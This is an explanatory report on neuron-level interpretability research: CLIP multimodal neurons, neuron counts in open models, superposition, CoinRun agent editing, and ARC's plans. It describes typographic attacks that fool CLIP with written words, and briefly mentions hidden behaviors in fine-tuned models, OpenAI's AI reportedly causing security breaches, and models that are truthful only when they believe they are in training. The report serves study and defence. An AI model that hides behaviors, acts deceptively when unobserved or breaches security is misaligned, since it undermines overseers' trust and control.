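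A more independent one came on November 23 from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but it would look like a typical polysemantic neuron to someone who examined only what makes it fire.

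A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This result favors Cammarata's view, but it is narrower than his 90% estimate because a neuron can fire for many unrelated reasons and still have a simple output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model's behavior with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

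Goodfire's 2.9% result came from a single model. On November 28, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group held the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up in every family of ordinary, or dense, models:

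| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts selected for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

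Inneratom-ai counted neurons without asking what they mean, so despite its title, the study doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. The group plans a labeling study to test that claim directly. But clean neurons wouldn't make a large model easy to understand, because explaining one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would still involve 286,000 neurons by the study's count. Testingthewaters pointed out that it is also unknown whether Goodfire's methods would work on companies' private models, whose architectures may differ.

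### Where superposition might still be

Cammarata's critics and supporters may partly be talking about different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models near full capacity do compress extra features into almost perpendicular directions, but only in the residual stream, not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more because the neurons of every layer pass information through its limited space. Compression everywhere would create too much noise, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. A Goodfire method for splitting a model into parts also found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which suggests the neurons aren't overcrowded.

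Cammarata could then be mostly right about neurons, but anyone who wants to read circuits would still have a serious problem. If an early neuron writes the vector w to the residual stream and a later neuron reads with the weights u, the effective connection between them is the product u·w. There are far more neurons than dimensions in the residual stream, so these products can't all be zero for unrelated pairs. Some connections will therefore look meaningful when they aren't.

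Turner, Wu and Batson studied this problem at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They define interference weights as connections between interpretable parts that are irrelevant to the model's behavior or harmful to it. Their paper came out in August, before Cammarata's essay, and still describes neurons as polysemantic. But they expect interference even between perfectly clean features, so their concern still applies if Cammarata is right. Tigges and colleagues trace how neurons affect one another in particular contexts, which is a sensible way around the problem but isn't the same as reading an algorithm from the weights, as Cammarata did for curves.

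### Goodfire and OpenAI

Cammarata's work has also attracted interest from OpenAI, his former employer. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable in another role.

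The two companies are working together anyway. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organizations that will examine its models from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyze the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. They will report primarily to OpenAI's researchers but plan to publish findings as the work goes on.

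Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also argues that the program as a whole falls short of Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

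## Gabriel Goh, Chelsea Voss, Michael Petrov and Jacob Hilton: research and later work

Goh, Voss and Petrov worked on *Multimodal Neurons*, the team's March 2021 study of CLIP. Hilton's main project with the group was *Understanding RL Vision*, published in 2020. Goh went on to lead image generation at OpenAI, and Hilton moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind mechanistic interpretability. Voss and Petrov stayed at OpenAI for years, but Voss's latest documented work there dates from 2024 and Petrov's from 2023.

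### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Goh and colleagues found neurons in the image network that respond to the same subject in several forms. Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

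In 2005, neuroscientists had described a similar neuron in a human brain, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. The resemblance in what the neurons respond to doesn't show that brains and CLIP produce these responses in the same way. CLIP's neurons also respond weakly to related things, so a Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama too. The researchers preferred to think of them as topic detectors because the term "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into them.

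The team checked a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. CLIP can often recognize that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP stores this knowledge across many neurons.

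Some neurons had learned prejudices from the internet. One associated the Middle East with terrorism, and another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the research, suggested that interpretability tools could help developers find such associations before they cause problems.

According to Goh and colleagues, Goh led the research, discovered the first multimodal neurons and built many of the tools. Petrov wrote software to collect the images that most strongly activated each neuron, and he and Goh found the Spider-Man neuron by looking through them. Voss tested the typographic attacks and wrote the section about them. The idea for the attacks came from Radford, who had first noticed that CLIP was learning to read.

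### The typographic attack

A typographic attack makes CLIP misname an object by adding a written word to the picture. In one example, a classifier built on CLIP gave a photograph of a Chihuahua the top label "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. After the researchers added the word "pizza" to the photograph eight times, the probability was 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua".

The neurons explain why this works. A simple classifier built on CLIP gives each possible label a score:

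score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Here a₁, a₂, … are the activations of CLIP's neurons, and w₁, w₂, … are the label's weights. One neuron responds to piggy banks, so its activation raises the score for the label "piggy bank". The same neuron also responds to a row of dollar signs, so dollar signs on a photograph of a dog raise the "piggy bank" score too, sometimes above the score for every breed of dog.

CLIP can also classify a picture without a separate classifier, by comparing it with written labels. In a simplified form that ignores position, the score is then

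score = xᵀWy / (‖x‖‖y‖)

where x is the list of neuron activations, y represents the text of the label, and W is a learned matrix. For any one label, Wy does the job of the weights in the first formula, so the same trick works. Voss confirmed the attacks with both methods.

To measure how often these attacks succeed, the team added text to 1,000 ImageNet images at eight fixed positions. An attack succeeded if it made the intended wrong label the most likely one, unless the image already had that label.

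| Text added | Intended wrong label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached 97%. Without any added text, the classifier labeled 74.2% of the images correctly.

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that respond to particular kinds of text. They found "shark" by trying short label names. The attacks found through neurons are better evidence for interpretability, because the researchers predicted a mistake from what they saw inside the network. The dollar signs worked only about a third of the time, but few people would have thought of them without seeing the neuron.

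These rates are for digitally added text. As a proof of concept, the team also fooled CLIP with handwritten labels on real objects. This attack needs only pen and paper, unlike earlier attacks of this kind, which needed a computer to design a special sticker.

If someone sticks a note reading "iPod" on an apple and CLIP labels the picture "iPod", CLIP may still have recognized the apple, because the picture contains both the apple and the word and the test allows only one answer. The attack is still a problem for any system that acts on that answer.

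Researchers are still studying typographic attacks. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) presents a defense that requires no retraining and improves robustness by up to 19.6% on a set of images with added text. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for newer models that combine images and text. The benchmark contains photographs of real attacks, versions with the text removed, and versions with the text added digitally, so researchers can isolate the effect of the text.

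### Goh: from circuits to image generation

Goh found the Clarity team's first circuit motif, a pattern of weights that recurs in different circuits. In this motif, negative weights make a neuron more specialized. For example, a neuron might have a positive weight from a general detector and negative weights from detectors of the cases it should ignore, so it responds only to the remaining cases.

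Goh and 11 others wrote the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP. The same year he co-wrote the paper on DALL-E, OpenAI's first model for making pictures from written descriptions, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper on using GPT-4 to explain neurons.

By then Goh was moving from studying image models to building them. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) lists him as the leader for image generation and as one of six foundational researchers. OpenAI trained this model on images and text together, and promoted its ability to write text accurately in pictures. *New ChatGPT Images is here* credits him as research lead for the next major version, released on December 16, 2025.

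In 2026 he led the team behind its successor, GPT Image 2, according to *GPT Image 2 Team Revealed*, an unofficial web page that also gives 2019 as the year he joined OpenAI. The page is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own credits but is consistent with them.

### Petrov, Voss and the team's tools

Petrov, Schubert and Carter were the main contributors to Microscope, a public website for browsing the neurons of several widely studied image models. OpenAI released it in April 2020, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

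OpenAI's *Microscope* explains its purpose with an example. Suppose a researcher claims that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Each neuron had its own page, so skeptics could follow three links and check the images in seconds instead of minutes. They also didn't have to generate the images, which can take hundreds of GPU hours for a whole model. But the images could only help people check what each neuron detects, and the claim that the network builds one neuron from two others also depends on the weights.

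In March 2021 the team added the neurons of a CLIP model to Microscope, after Petrov had helped Goh with the difficult job of adapting the site. It is unclear whether the site still works.

Voss and Petrov also led three of the Circuits thread's last articles:

- *Visualizing Weights*, led by Voss, is mainly about method, and presents ways of showing weights in context.
- *Branch Specialization*, also led by Voss, studies networks that split some of their layers into parallel branches. Neurons with related jobs tend to gather in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related features are in just one of four branches, as the newsletter Dynamically Typed noted in its summary.
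- *Weight Banding*, led by Petrov, found horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer of three well-known networks, InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in a fourth, AlexNet.

*Branch Specialization* suggested that a feedback loop during training causes the grouping. Once the early part of a branch detects features useful for recognizing curves, curve detectors form most easily in the later part of that branch. Those detectors then lead the early part to develop more such features.

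The proposed cause of the stripes is global average pooling, a step that averages each neuron's activations over the whole picture and so discards their positions. The stripes may preserve some information about what was higher or lower in the picture. Dynamically Typed pointed out that AlexNet doesn't use this kind of pooling, which fits the explanation. But AlexNet differs from the other three networks in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that pooling causes the stripes.

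Voss had come to neural networks from computer science and biology. Voss completed a master's degree at MIT, with a thesis on programming languages for computational biology, and in 2016 became a software engineer at Wave, a money-transfer company. The biology background probably explains why *Zoom In* thanks Voss for references about systems biology.

Voss's later work at OpenAI was mostly on products and on testing models. Voss's own *Publications* list includes the DALL-E paper, DALL-E 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits Voss as "Eval execution lead", a leading role in evaluating the model, and as one of the people who tried to make it misbehave before release. Voss's latest documented credit is as a contributor to o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model.

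Petrov co-wrote the 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code, and the GPT-4 report. Petrov's last documented role was on the version of GPT-4 that can process images. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists Petrov as one of four people under "Hardware correctness".

### Hilton: reading and editing a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* examined whether the team's approach would work on a network that acts instead of labeling pictures. Hilton and his co-authors trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent must reach a coin at the end of each level without hitting buzzsaws or enemies. At each step, the network receives a small image of the game and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of its chance of success, called the value function.

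The researchers calculated how much the activations in one layer raised or lowered the value function. They then grouped these activations into a few features, several of which matched objects in the game. This helped them diagnose mistakes. At one point the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

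To test whether they had understood the features correctly, they edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to one kind of object at a time. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Multiple or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
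| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit had the effect the researchers predicted and almost no effect on other failures. The enemy edit was less precise and also increased failures caused by enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent. With buzzsaws visible, the edited agent hit far fewer of them than the original agent did when they were invisible. The edited network must therefore have had another way of detecting buzzsaws, which the researchers hadn't found.

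### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and his co-authors found the middle layer much easier to interpret than the others. That layer represents objects, and CoinRun randomizes how objects are arranged. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as the arrangement of objects, if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. They reasoned that a network can memorize a few game levels using irrelevant details, but needs general features to handle many different ones.

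They tested this by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated how interpretable each agent's features were. On average, they judged 20% of features interpretable in the agents trained on 100 levels, and 84% in those trained on 100,000. Success on unfamiliar levels rose from about 63% to 99%.

The ratings were subjective, however. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher considered 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The authors called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

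Another experiment suggested the hypothesis needed refining. Feature visualization produced only clouds of color for this network, so the researchers retrained it on a version of the game in which the objects' appearance also varied, but the pictures didn't improve. They thought the agent could still win by relying on small patterns of pixels, in which case more variety would help only if the task forced the network to deal with it.

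### Hilton at the Alignment Research Center

Hilton has a PhD in set theory, according to MATS. At OpenAI he also worked on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, and on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers.

Jacob Hilton left OpenAI in 2023. In May 2024 he said publicly that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left, only to avoid losing equity he had already earned. The agreement also barred him from revealing that it existed. OpenAI had just released him from it, after press reports about such agreements. The next month he and other current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the companies not to enforce such agreements over risk-related criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns.

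Hilton was executive director of ARC until Paul Christiano returned to that post in 2026. Hilton is now vice president of research. ARC's website lists five full-time researchers, including Hilton and Christiano.

ARC wants to predict a network's behavior from the way it works, without simply running it and watching. Christiano's example is a set of random math problems. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can work out the answer from its weights. ARC's plan has three steps:

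1. Develop software that finds explanations for a network's behavior during training.
2. Use the explanations to predict how the network will behave in new situations, such as whether it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.
3. Use those predictions to design a better training objective.

The Clarity team also judged explanations by their predictions, but its members worked out those explanations by hand, one circuit at a time. ARC needs an automatic method that works on models with trillions of parameters. Its standard is also stricter, because a description of what each neuron detects isn't enough to calculate how often a model will be right. Hilton's objection that Cammarata's essay exaggerates how much researchers understand fits this standard.

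Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be about as easy as training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
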